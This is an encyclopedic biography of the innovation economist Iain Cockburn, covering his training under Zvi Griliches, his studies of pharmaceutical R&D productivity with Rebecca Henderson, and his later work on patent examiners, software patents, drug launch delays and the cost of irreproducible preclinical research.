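# Iain Cockburn, economist of innovation

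## Education, early posts and first research, 1984–1999

Iain Cockburn is an economist at Boston University's Questrom School of Business who studies how companies produce and profit from new technology. Other economists read Cockburn's work mainly for its measurements, which at first covered how drug companies discover medicines and later covered patents and artificial intelligence. Cockburn has also advised government agencies in the United States, Britain and Canada on intellectual property, according to Boston University's profile *Iain Cockburn*.

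Cockburn took a first-class degree in economics at Queen Mary College, University of London, in 1984 and won a Kennedy Scholarship, which sends British graduates to Harvard or MIT. Cockburn's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a Harvard master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1990, with a thesis titled *Essays on the Analysis of Technical Change*. The supervisor was Zvi Griliches, a Harvard professor who had studied how to measure technological progress for more than thirty years.

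Cockburn's first academic job, begun in July 1989 before finishing the doctorate, was as an assistant professor in the Faculty of Commerce at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Cockburn stayed at that rank for eight years, with a half-year visit to MIT in 1993 and a year back at Harvard in 1996–97, and received tenure in July 1997. A year later Cockburn became VanDusen Professor of Business Administration, the last post there before moving to Boston University in 1999. Cockburn spent much of the Vancouver period studying drug discovery with Rebecca Henderson of MIT.

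Cockburn's papers from those years also list an affiliation with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit network of more than 1,900 academic economists, founded in 1920 and based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He is now an NBER research associate. Research associates keep their university posts, meet several times a year with others in their field and can circulate findings as NBER working papers before journal review. Under current rules, only tenured professors can hold that title, so Cockburn was probably a faculty research fellow, the junior title, in the early 1990s.

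### What economists of innovation try to measure

Much of Cockburn's work concerns R&D productivity, which is the useful output of research, such as patents or new drugs, per unit of money or effort spent. Spending is fairly easy to find in company accounts, but output is much harder to measure, so researchers usually use patents as a substitute.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or using a new device or process for a fixed term, which was 17 years in the United States when Griliches surveyed the field in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990). Patent counts are plentiful and go back more than a century. But some inventions do not qualify, firms choose not to patent others, and patents range from trivial to extremely valuable. The standard for approval is also not high, as American examiners eventually approved about two-thirds of applications.

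Griliches reduced the problem to three equations. In them, R is research spending, and K is the economically valuable knowledge it creates, which nobody can observe directly. P is patents, and Z is something that knowledge ought to affect, such as profits or the share price.

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

Here u is luck in research, v is the error in using patents to measure knowledge, and e is everything else that affects Z. If v is large compared with u, research spending may be a better proxy for knowledge than the patent count. In the evidence Griliches reviewed, differences in R&D spending accounted for around 90% of the variation in patents across firms, but about 30% of the variation within a firm over time. A patent count is therefore a decent guide to which firms invent a lot, but a poor guide to whether a particular firm has had a good year.

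Research also benefits organisations or projects that did not pay for it, which economists call a spillover. Griliches described work by Adam Jaffe, another economist in the NBER group, who sorted companies by the kinds of patents they held. Companies obtained more patents per research dollar when others with similar kinds of patents did more research. However, firms that did little research of their own had lower profits when those other companies did more.

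Spillovers can lead firms to invest too little in research. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a project that will bring it $8 million and its rivals $15 million. The project is worth $23 million to all of them together, but the firm would lose $2 million, so it doesn't invest. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) point out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that economists have recognised this risk at least since papers by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. The risk is greatest in basic research and wherever inventors can keep little of the value of their work. A patent lets the inventor keep more of that value, but it also creates a temporary monopoly.

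### Hybrid corn and the method of invention

Griliches came to these questions through agriculture. In his University of Chicago dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he tried to explain why farmers in some states adopted hybrid seed years before farmers in others. The difference depended partly on the kind of invention hybrid corn was.

To make a hybrid, breeders first self-pollinate corn plants for four or more years and discard the poor ones. The surviving inbred lines yield less than ordinary corn, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some crosses do much better than the original varieties. The botanist G. H. Shull suggested this approach in 1908, but the seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents, so it was scarce and expensive. Ten years later, Donald F. Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station solved this problem with the double cross, in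 which breeders cross line A with line B and line C with line D, then cross the two offspring. The seed sold to farmers then grows on a vigorous plant, so companies can produce it at a reasonable price.

No double cross suited the whole country, so breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and the southern states got theirs much later than the Corn Belt. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Economists now use "method of invention" for a discovery that gives researchers a new way to create many products, rather than a single new product. The value of the double cross is the extra corn from every variety bred with it, less the cost of breeding each one, whereas a new variety bred for Iowa is worth only the extra corn it yields where Iowa's conditions hold.

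That cost gave Griliches an explanation for the delays. For 31 states and 132 smaller districts, the dissertation fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

In this formula P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, b is the speed of the climb, and a fixes when the climb begins. (P and K have different meanings in the patent equations.) In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches's article in *Econometrica* the same year again reduced the differences between areas to these starting dates, speeds and ceilings. Seed producers entered first where it was most profitable, which depended on how densely farmers planted corn and on what it cost to develop and market a suitable hybrid. Speeds and ceilings depended at least partly on how much farmers gained by switching.

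The curves fit very well, but that does not prove that profit alone led farmers to adopt hybrids. Griliches did not examine the droughts of the 1930s, which may have pushed farmers towards hybrids if those plants coped better with dry weather. The idea of a method of invention does not depend on profit being the only cause. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, applied the idea to the modern crop varieties that spread through developing countries, where each location also needed its own breeding programme before the method was useful there.

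### What investors pay for research

Cockburn wrote his first journal article with Griliches during his doctorate. It used share prices to study the knowledge companies gain from research, which cannot be observed directly. If investors expect a company's research to pay off, its market value should exceed the value of its buildings and machines. The article came out in the *American Economic Review* in 1988, after a working paper by Cockburn and Griliches (1987), *Industry Effects and Appropriability Measures in the Stock Markets Valuation of R&D*.

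The model behind this kind of study is short:

V = q(A + gK)

V is the market value of the firm, A is what it would cost to replace its tangible assets, and K is its stock of knowledge. g is the price investors put on a dollar of knowledge relative to a dollar of tangible assets, and q is the general premium or discount at which the firm trades. Using data on 722 firms, Cockburn and Griliches measured knowledge in two ways, by adding up past R&D spending, with 15% written off each year, and by adding up past patents, with 30% written off each year. In the results that Griliches reprinted, the patent figures can be read as millions of dollars per recent patent.

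| What the equation includes | Patents | Past R&D | New R&D | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.493 | – | – | 2.7% |
| Patents and past R&D | 0.111 | 1.374 | – | 12.5% |
| Patents, past R&D and new R&D | 0.246 | 0.741 | 11.99 | 25.8% |

On its own, a recent patent is associated with about $500,000 of extra market value. When the equation includes past R&D, that estimate drops to $111,000, with a margin of error that includes zero. It rises to about half the original figure when the equation also includes new R&D, meaning current spending beyond what replaces the 15% written off. R&D spending is the stronger variable throughout. Cockburn and Griliches concluded that R&D measures the inputs to innovation better than patents measure its outputs.

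They also tested whether investors pay more for research in industries where firms can keep the returns from it, which economists call appropriability. They used the Yale Survey, in which Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) questioned senior R&D executives about more than a hundred manufacturing industries. A large improvement in the rated effectiveness of patents (two standard deviations) raised the estimated value of an average firm's patent from $0.4 million to $1.0 million when the equation excluded R&D. With R&D included, the same improvement roughly doubled what investors paid for knowledge of this kind. Other ways of protecting an invention had no measurable effect.

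Ceccagnoli (2008), in a study of patenting and firm performance, cites the article as showing that the returns to innovation depend critically on patent protection. This is a fair reading of the direction of the result, but the estimated size is less reliable. The survey scores are executives' opinions, averaged by industry, and an attempt to correct for sampling error in them had little success. Industries with strong patents may also differ in other ways that investors care about. Griliches later calculated that, in year-to-year data, changes in patent numbers could explain less than 0.1% of the unexpected changes in a company's market value.

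### Generic drugs and the price index

In the second paper, *Generics and New Goods in Pharmaceutical Price Indexes*, Griliches and Cockburn (1993) showed that official methods could produce a rise in an index of drug prices after a drug's patent expired, even though other manufacturers could then sell generic versions at much lower prices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies these generics as equivalent to the brand.

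In a hypothetical case, a brand-name drug costs $100, and an identical generic enters at $50 and takes half the unit sales while the brand keeps its price. If statisticians treat the generic as a separate product, they have no earlier price to compare with its $50, and the brand still costs $100, so the price index does not fall. If they treat the two as the same product, the average price falls 25%, from $100 to $75.

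Griliches and Cockburn thought that both answers were too extreme. Some patients and doctors stay with the brand at double the price or more, so they evidently do not regard the two as identical. Those who switch are clearly better off, and the first method ignores their gain. Measuring it requires the reservation price, the highest price at which each buyer would have accepted the generic. For people who switched, this must lie between the generic price and the brand price. Griliches and Cockburn assumed that reservation prices were spread evenly over that range, which puts the average at the midpoint, or $75 in the example. Five packs of each kind now cost $750. At the old brand price and the switchers' average reservation price, they would have cost $875, so the index falls by about 14%.

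The data were monthly wholesale prices and quantities for two antibiotics, cephalexin (Eli Lilly's Keflex) and cephradine (Squibb's Velosef). Cephalexin lost its patent in April 1987. By September 1990 generics sold for about a quarter of the brand price and made up 83% of the quantity, and Lilly had raised its own price. An index that imitated the US Bureau of Labor Statistics procedure rose 14% over the period. An index that treated brand and generic as the same product fell 53%. The index that Griliches and Cockburn preferred fell 48%, a figure they repeated in the *American Economic Review* version (Griliches and Cockburn 1994).

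The 48% is hard to reconcile with the detailed results in the working paper, which put the preferred index at 0.62 of its starting level three years after generics arrived, a fall of 38%. The smaller fall fits better with a method that counts only half the price gap. Prices fell substantially on either figure. The differences between methods were smaller for cephradine. After three years, the official method showed no change, while the preferred index had fallen 21% and the same-product index 30%.

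The refusal to compare generics with brands explained only part of the gap. For cephalexin, about 42% of the difference between the two extremes arose because the official procedure brought generics in late and gave them too small a weight, which then stayed fixed while their sales grew. The generic share of cephalexin rose from nothing to 55% in the first six months, although the discount hardly changed after the first month. Buyers were still finding out about the cheaper version, and an index that counts only the first month's switchers leaves out the gains to those who switch later.

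The midpoint is the weakest part of the method. A straight-line relation between discount and market share fitted the data slightly better than the alternatives, but Griliches and Cockburn acknowledged that the range of discounts they observed was too narrow to settle the matter. Other methods they tried gave larger price falls, so the midpoint may understate the gain. They also studied only two drugs, and set aside the question of who the buyer is when a doctor chooses the drug and an insurer may pay. They advised statistical agencies to include new products sooner and to count at least half of the price difference as a real fall in price. With the MIT economist Ernst Berndt, they extended the work to antidepressants in *Pharmaceutical Innovations and Market Dynamics* (1996).

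## Research with Rebecca Henderson on how drug companies discover medicines, 1991–2001

In 1991 Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson won a grant of $170,000 to find out why some drug companies get more from their research than others. Cockburn names the funders as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Bristol-Myers Squibb, and the industry's trade association. The Sloan Foundation and an MIT programme on the drug industry gave two more grants of $120,000 each, in 1995 and 1997.

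Ten American and European companies, most of them large, gave Henderson and Cockburn internal records showing how they divided R&D spending between areas such as heart disease and depression, and between finding new compounds and testing them in patients. Company accounts don't show this breakdown. The records covered individual research programmes for up to 30 years, between 1961 and 1990. The ten firms did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003).

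### Company size and the range of research

A big drug company might gain from economies of scale, which come from doing more of the same work, for instance by spreading the cost of a laboratory over more projects. It might also gain from economies of scope, which come from doing different kinds of work side by side, for instance when a team looking for one drug learns something useful to a team looking for another.

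To tell them apart, Henderson and Cockburn counted the important patents that came out of each programme. They related that count to the programme's own spending, the firm's total research spending, the number of programmes on which the firm spent more than $500,000 a year, and the results of related programmes inside the firm and at its rivals. *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (2006), a later paper that Cockburn and Henderson wrote with the economists Furman and Kyle, counts a patent as important if the company obtained it in at least two of the three main markets (the European Union, Japan and the United States). This leaves out patents that a company did not pursue, or did not win, outside one market.

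Economists usually report results of this kind as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of patents with respect to a programme's spending were 0.5, an invented figure, doubling the spending would multiply the patents by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The programme would get about 41% more patents for 100% more money. Returns to scale are increasing only if the elasticity is above 1, so that doubling the spending more than doubles the output.

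Henderson and Cockburn (1993), in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, found no increasing returns, either for single programmes or for whole firms. The published article, *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996), seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It reported that larger research efforts were more productive because of economies of scale and economies of scope, as a diverse set of projects captured more spillovers.

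The two findings are compatible, and the working paper in fact contained both. Alongside the missing increasing returns, it listed three benefits of running a programme inside a larger and more varied research organisation: shared fixed costs, knowledge that crosses from one programme to another, and a better ability to absorb spillovers. A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

patents = c × (programme spending)^0.5 × (firm spending)^0.3

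Here c is a constant, and the exponents are again invented. If two programmes each spend $10 million, but one is in a firm with twice the total research budget, the programme in the larger firm gets 23% more patents, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. If a firm doubles the budget of every programme, its total budget also doubles, but its patents rise by only 74%, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Each programme therefore benefits from being in a larger firm, even though the firm as a whole shows no increasing returns.

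According to AcaWiki's volunteer-written summary of their article *Scale, scope, and spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn thought earlier economists had found no link between firm size and research productivity because they had lumped each firm's programmes together.

In the article, Henderson and Cockburn suggested that competition policy might be right to tolerate the higher prices that large firms with market power can charge, in exchange for better innovation. This conclusion suited the large drug companies, which had supplied the data and some of the funding. The data were proprietary, so other economists could not easily check the estimates.

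The evidence for scale and scope also has a more technical problem. Danzon and colleagues point out that much of the variation in these records is within the ten firms over time rather than between firms. Most of the firms grew and took on more kinds of research over those three decades while the science also improved, so some of the gain that seems to come from size may come from better biology. Henderson and Cockburn wrote in the working paper that part of the difference between firms reflected hard-to-measure aspects of innovative capability.

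The evidence on spillovers from rivals is also less settled than the 1996 article implies. Furman and colleagues matched patents from a sample of multinational drug companies in the 1980s to scientific papers on the same class of disease, including papers written within 35 miles of each firm's laboratories. Firms obtained more patents where universities and other public institutions had published more, but fewer where other companies had. Competitors may have discouraged each other or used up the easier discoveries, even if they also learned from each other.

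### From rats to enzymes

The ten firms' records cover a period when companies changed how they looked for drugs. After the Second World War, many diseases had no treatment, and companies knew little about the biology of most of them. So they tested thousands of compounds and watched for a useful effect, an approach now known as random screening. In *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001), Cockburn and Henderson describe companies collecting new samples from swamps, streams and soil. To find a drug for high blood pressure, researchers injected compounds into rats with high blood pressure and checked whether it fell. They didn't need to know why a compound worked, and they sometimes found a drug for one disease while looking for a treatment for another.

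Science-driven drug discovery starts from knowledge of how a disease works in the body. By 1972 the medical researcher John Laragh and others, working with public money, had clarified one of the systems that regulate blood pressure. One step in that system depends on angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE), so a compound that blocks ACE ought to lower blood pressure. By 1975 several companies had designed tests based on this research. Instead of testing compounds on rats, the companies could use a chemical reaction to look for anything that inhibited the enzyme. In 1977 the drug company Squibb synthesised captopril, the first of the very successful ACE inhibitors.

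The new tests also let companies examine compounds that they could not test in animals. Natural products of fermentation, a good source of antibiotics, were often available only in tiny amounts, or set off so many reactions in a living animal that researchers could not tell what the compounds were doing. Testing them on a single enzyme avoided much of these problems.

Random screening had worked well, however, and companies never gave it up. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, cite a review in which screening had contributed to 25 of 32 important drugs. The two approaches also overlap, since a company that knows which enzyme to block still has to screen compounds to find one that blocks it.

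### Twenty-one important drugs

Much of the biology behind the new approach came from government-funded laboratories. In *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*, Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues report that funding for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) nearly tripled in real terms between 1970 and 1995, to more than $8.8 billion a year. That was roughly what all American drug companies together spent on research.

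Cockburn and Henderson compiled histories of 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992, which two industry experts had chosen as the drugs with the most effect on medical practice. Companies developed five of the 21, or 24%, with essentially no input from the public sector. In other researchers' earlier study of older drugs, the share was 38%.

The histories also suggest that public research mattered more under the newer methods. Public researchers made the key early discovery for two of the drugs that came from random screening, but for all except two of the rest. Drugs sometimes reached patients long after the discoveries that made them possible. Captopril took 16 years, and the migraine drug sumatriptan took 35.

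The sample is too small to establish a trend, and it contains only successes, so it does not show how often companies followed public research without finding a drug. It is also hard to say who discovered a drug. A public-sector researcher first made AZT in the early 1960s as a possible cancer treatment, and it then sat for years in Burroughs Wellcome's compound library. The company sent it with about a dozen other candidates for testing against HIV in a screen that the NIH had developed, then ran the clinical trials itself. NIH scientists later claimed a share of the patents and lost in court. Cockburn and Henderson admitted that choosing a single key discovery for each drug was bound to be contentious.

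### Scientists who publish

A company that depends on new biology has to keep up with the scientists who produce it, most of whom work in universities and build their reputations by publishing. Some drug companies began to judge their own researchers by their publications too. In *Measuring Competence* (1994), Henderson and Cockburn used interviews at the ten firms to rate how much each one considered a scientist's standing among outside peers in promotions. The firms that did so had higher research productivity.

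Promoting scientists for their publications might help a drug company for several reasons. Scientists who want promotion have to produce research that passes peer review, which keeps the company near the front of its field. Good researchers are more willing to join a company that lets them publish, and Stern found that they accept lower salaries in return. University scientists are also more likely to share what they know with someone they regard as a colleague. But one manager told Henderson and Cockburn that publishing wasted time that could go into the search for new drugs.

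Cockburn and colleagues later acknowledged that the promotion ratings came from interviews by a single researcher, which made it difficult to answer doubts about the ratings' reliability. A company that rewards publication may also be well managed in other ways that the interviews did not capture.

Cockburn and Henderson next tried a measure that did not depend on anyone's judgement. *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997) counted the scientific papers that company researchers had written with publicly funded scientists. Firms with closer links of this kind obtained a larger number of important patents per research dollar. In the version published in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* in 1998, differences in these links corresponded to differences of up to 30% in research productivity.

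This is a correlation, and Cockburn and Henderson were cautious about relying on it. The firms with many university co-authors also employed more star scientists and were more likely to promote people for their scientific reputation, and they may have had better staff in ways nobody measured. The correlation therefore does not show that a firm could raise its output by 30% just by asking its scientists to write more papers with professors. The estimate also leaves out any public knowledge that all firms could use equally, so it may understate what the industry gains from public research.

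The same 2001 chapter also gives a rate of return on public biomedical research of up to 30% a year, measured by the research's effect on company research. This is close to the top of the 11% to 32% range that the economist Andrew Toole had estimated for drug companies' return on public investment in science.

### Why companies were slow to change

In the 1999 study, Cockburn, Henderson and Scott Stern, an economist then at MIT, asked why some companies took more than a decade to adopt science-driven discovery if it raised productivity so much. They widened the sample to 16 firms, which accounted for about half of US drug sales in 1993, and replaced the interview ratings with a measure from public records. For each firm and year, they calculated the share of researchers named on its patents who had also published a scientific paper within two years of the patent application.

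At the start of the period, in 1980, this share ranged from 23% at one firm to 76% at another. By the early 1990s the average was much higher and the firms were closer together. To explain the differences, Cockburn and colleagues used the S-shaped curve that Griliches had fitted to the spread of hybrid corn. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b·y₀ + c·(y₀ × t) + other factors

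Here y is the share of inventors who publish, y₀ is the firm's initial share, and t is the number of years since the start. A positive b means that firms that began ahead tended to stay ahead, and a negative c means that their lead shrank over time. The estimate of b was positive and that of c was negative, and the initial differences lasted more than ten years.

Interviews at seven companies suggested several sources of the head starts. Firms that already respected basic research could more easily hire scientists who wanted to publish, and those with laboratories near a university could more easily keep in touch with academic work. Sometimes the cause was one new research director, or a successful drug that brought in surplus cash. Biology had proved useful early in developing heart and blood-pressure drugs, so companies that sold many of them recognized its value sooner than those that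 relied on drugs for infections.

Publication is only a proxy for how a company looks for drugs. Matching thousands of names between patents and papers also introduced errors, and the equation assumes that a firm's starting position and other characteristics have separate effects. The lasting influence of the starting position is easier to accept than any one explanation of it, because the interviewees were looking back up to twenty years and knew which companies had done well.

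Cockburn, Henderson and Stern returned to the subject a year later in *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage* (2000), partly in response to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He had argued that many apparently well-managed companies were just lucky, because they had started with resources that happened to suit later conditions. The three economists found some support for this, since companies' starting positions had a long influence. But the companies that were furthest behind also moved fastest to catch up, so managers did respond to what they saw. Market share and the mix of sales also played a modest part.

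### Clinical trials and a wider sample

A promising compound still has to go through clinical trials. Phase 1 tests its safety in healthy people, phase 2 looks for an effect in a small group of patients, and phase 3 repeats the test in a large group. In *Scale and scope in drug development* (2001), Cockburn and Henderson studied the ten firms again to see whether size and variety helped at this stage. They recorded whether each project that had entered human trials ended in an application for approval.

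Projects did better in firms with a wider range of programmes, but a firm's total spending on development made no difference. The advantage of a wider range was no longer statistically significant when Cockburn and Henderson added firm fixed effects, which give each company its own baseline rate of success. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, take this to mean that something else about the companies, such as their strategy, might explain why some had more success. The same doubt applies to the earlier findings on promotion and university links, because good management could explain both the practices and the results.

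Danzon and colleagues studied a much wider sample of 1,910 compounds that more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. They measured a firm's experience by the number of compounds it had worked on before. Experience made little difference in phase 1 but helped a great deal in the later trials, which were larger and more complicated. Each additional compound added less, and beyond a certain size they found no further gain. Large drug companies were merging at the time and often cited economies of scale and scope in research as a reason.

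Unlike Cockburn and Henderson, they found an advantage in narrower scope. Drugs from firms that concentrated on fewer kinds of disease were more likely to get through phase 3. This does not refute the 1996 article, which studied how firms discovered compounds, not how they tested them, and the industry had changed in the meantime. By the 1990s small firms could hire contractors to run their trials or license a drug to a more experienced partner. In this sample, companies developed 62% of the phase 3 drugs in alliances, and those drugs were more likely to succeed.

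The finding in favour of focused firms isn't very robust either. The 2003 version of Danzon and colleagues' paper found the advantage in phase 2 instead of phase 3.

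## Patents, access to medicines and the reliability of research, 1999–2016

Cockburn joined Boston University in September 1999 as a professor of finance and economics. According to his curriculum vitae, he became the Richard C. Shipley Professor in July 2011 and chair of the Strategy and Innovation Department in July 2016. He and Henderson had earlier studied the inner workings of drug companies. Much of his research in Boston dealt with the rules and conditions under which companies work, starting with patent examiners.

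### Patent examiners and the courts

In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002) asked whether examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office differ, and whether the differences show up later in court. They interviewed about 20 current or former examiners and as many patent attorneys, and concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as patent examiners". Economists who count patents often assume instead that the office applies one standard to all of them.

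A supervisor assigns each patent application to one examiner, who usually keeps it to the end. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications for evidence that the invention is old or obvious, and usually begins by rejecting some of the claims, the statements that define what the patent covers. The applicant then narrows the claims or disputes the rejection. Examiners can differ in how they search and in how broad a claim they accept.

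A patent's breadth is hard to measure, so the three economists used citations as a proxy. A broad patent restricts more later inventions, so later patents should cite it more. If one examiner's patents receive far more citations than others from the same field and year, that examiner may be allowing broader claims.

Between 1997 and 2000, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, the main US court for patent appeals, ruled on the validity of the 182 patents in the sample and upheld 48% of them. The economists also collected the other patents the same examiners had handled, almost 300,000 in all. A disputed patent was about 14 percentage points less likely to be upheld if its examiner's patents averaged 3.5 more citations each (one standard deviation). An examiner's experience made no measurable difference, although critics had blamed bad patents on the rapid hiring of new staff.

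The part of the disputed patent's citation count that followed from the examiner's general average predicted the ruling, but the count itself did not. This makes sense if the average reflects the examiner's generosity, because a patent can also attract citations by covering an important invention, which is no reason for a court to strike it down.

The main weakness is the sample. With only 182 patents, the margin of error around the 14 points runs from roughly 4 to 25. Few disputes reach an appeals court, and those that do involve unusually valuable or ambiguous patents. The published version, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003), also gave more room to the alternative explanation that some examiners specialise in fast-moving technologies where every patent gets many citations. The result became stronger when they compared patents within narrow fields, which counts against this explanation without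 ruling it out. Feng and Jaravel, in *Crafting IP*, later found that examiners affect both the value of the patents they grant and the citations those patents receive. The evidence that examiners differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for a link to court rulings.

### Patent thickets in software

In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed patents on software tied to a physical process, such as running a machine. The patent office accepted software more generally from 1996, and an appeals court decision in 1998, State Street, opened the way for patents on financial and business software. Software patents multiplied, and a company entering a market could now face a patent thicket, a mass of patents it had to license, invent around or risk infringing.

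In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, published in *Management Science* in 2011, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010) tested whether patent thickets keep companies out of markets. They used a commercial directory to identify which companies sold products in 27 narrow software markets between 1990 and 2004, and matched each market to the relevant patent classes. The average market had almost 2,400 patents in force, though only a small fraction of these would apply to any one product.

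A 10% increase in the number of patents was associated with a 3–8% fall in the rate of entry. Companies that had applied for relevant patents were at least twice as likely to enter as similar companies that had not. That advantage shrank to about 45% when Cockburn and MacGarvie accounted for the possibility that better companies both patent more and enter more markets.

It is hard to tell from such figures whether patents cause the fall in entry, since established companies may file more patents when they expect competition. To address this problem, Cockburn and MacGarvie used the changes in the law, which affected different kinds of software at different times and made existing patents more likely to be upheld in court. Patents took almost three years on average to be granted, so most of those granted soon after a change came from applications filed before it. If patents deter entry, the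 same number of patents should deter more companies after the change.

The link between software patents and lower market entry grew only slightly stronger after the legal changes. A 10% increase in patents was then associated with about 1% less entry on top of the original effect, or about 3% less for young, specialised companies. This additional effect has the best claim to be causal, but it is much smaller than the headline figure. Cockburn and MacGarvie acknowledged that it was open to interpretation, because nobody knows how much the legal changes strengthened the patents. They also chose markets with many patents and distinctive technical vocabulary, so the result may not hold elsewhere. An unrestricted grant from Microsoft helped them get access to the data. Microsoft had supported software patents at government hearings in 1994, so the finding did not obviously serve its interests.

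### Was drug research in crisis?

In January 2006 the *New York Times* reported that the number of new drugs approved by the FDA had fallen by more than half since 1996, while research spending had more than doubled. In *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?* (2007), Cockburn argued that the decline was greatly exaggerated.

The first problem was that the comparison started from a peak in approvals, which made almost any later year look bad. A 1992 law created that peak by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, who then cleared a backlog. According to a model that Cockburn took from Ernst Berndt and other economists, approvals would otherwise have peaked at 55 in 1998 instead of 62 in 1996. By 2002 the law had added only 13 approvals to a total of 389, so it mostly made approvals happen earlier.

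Inflation also exaggerated the growth in spending. Spending by the large US-based companies grew 8.8% a year between 1996 and 2005, but only 5.4% a year after Cockburn adjusted for the rising price of research. Over the nine years, that adjustment reduces total growth from more than 100% to about 60%.

Counting approvals also gives a major advance the same weight as a near copy of an existing drug, and leaves out new uses for old drugs. Cockburn, Berndt and Karen Grépin had studied three important classes of drugs and found that, in two of them, 70–80% of use was for conditions other than the one in the original approval.

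A drug takes many years to develop, so the approvals of 2005 came largely from research paid for in the 1990s. Cockburn expected the recent growth in spending to produce a surge in approvals over the following decade. The surge came late, with the FDA's drug centre approving only 21 new drugs in 2010 but averaging about 50 a year from 2017 to 2024. Spending also kept rising, so the increase in approvals does not show that companies were getting more for their money.

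Cockburn saw problems in drug research. The most careful estimate of the cost of each successful drug, including failures and the cost of capital, was $802 million, up from $318 million in a 1991 study (both in 2000 dollars). Among the ten largest companies, only 11% of the compounds tested in people reached the market, and the share of failures that companies blamed on cost or commercial prospects had risen from 5% in 1991 to 30% in 2000. Cockburn also doubted that the mergers of the 1990s had made research more efficient, since the merged companies were far larger than the size beyond which the ten-firm studies had found no further gains.

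The essay is more convincing about the faults of the usual measure than about what a better one would show. Cockburn thought it unlikely that the number of new drugs, weighted by quality, had fallen. But nobody had done the weighting for the hundreds of drugs involved, and the evidence he offered instead, such as high prices and growing sales, partly reflects marketing and insurance.

### When new drugs reach a country

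Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw of Berkeley and Mark Schankerman of the London School of Economics examined how far a country's own policies explain such delays. Lanjouw started the project but died in 2005, and Cockburn and Schankerman rebuilt the data from scratch and finished it.

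The data cover 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Companies launched 39% of the drugs in ten countries or fewer. Even after developing a drug, a company must pay for local approval, distribution and the education of doctors in each new country, so it launches the drug only where it expects enough profit. Long patents should therefore bring drugs sooner, and price controls should delay them.

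To measure this, the economists estimated the hazard of launch, which is the rate at which drugs not yet on sale in a country go on sale there:

h(t) = α·t^(α−1)·e^(βx)

Here t is the time since the drug's first launch anywhere, x stands for the country's policies and other characteristics, and β measures their effects. The estimate of α was 0.614, and because this is below 1, a launch becomes less likely the longer a country has waited. Dividing a policy's effect on the hazard by α gives its approximate effect on the delay. Strict price controls lowered the hazard by 15%, so they lengthened the delay by roughly a quarter (15% / 0.614 ≈ 24%).

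Patents of 18 years or more on the drug itself shortened the delay by about 55%, compared with no such patents. Shorter ones had little effect. Companies apply for patents early, and approval comes an average of ten years later, so a 12-year patent leaves almost no time to sell the drug without competition.

The main difficulty with the estimates is that governments do not choose these policies at random. A country may adopt strong patents because it already has a rich market or a domestic drug industry. The economists controlled for income, population and health spending, then used statistical methods meant to separate policy changes from their causes. The estimated effects became larger, with the extra delay from price controls rising from 25% to more than 80%. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of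 New Drugs*, by Danzon, Wang and Wang, also found longer delays where companies expected lower prices, using data from 25 markets in the 1990s.

A launch means only that a drug is on sale somewhere in the country. The study did not measure how many patients could afford it, and critics of drug patents in poor countries are mainly worried about price. Cockburn and colleagues cite research on India that found patents raised prices by only 3–6% on average, though the government's power to control prices may have limited the increase. The World Bank, the Brookings Institution and the foundation of the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business group, paid for the launch study at various stages.

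### The cost of research that others cannot repeat

Before a company tests a drug in people, researchers study it in cells and animals. In the 2007 essay, Cockburn had mentioned unreliable animal models as one reason so many drugs fail later. *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015) estimated the cost of preclinical results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. Leonard Freedman led the Global Biological Standards Institute, a non-profit that promotes better laboratory standards, and Timothy Simcoe was a colleague of Cockburn's at Boston University.

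Their headline figure is the product of two numbers. They estimated that the United States spent $56.4 billion a year on preclinical research, about half of its total spending on life science research, and that at least 50% of preclinical studies were irreproducible:

$56.4 billion × 0.5 = $28.2 billion

The weakest part of the estimate is the 50% rate, which comes from a small number of earlier studies that looked at different fields and defined failure differently. Each change of ten percentage points in the rate changes the estimate by $5.6 billion, so a rate of 25% would give $14 billion and 75% would give $42 billion.

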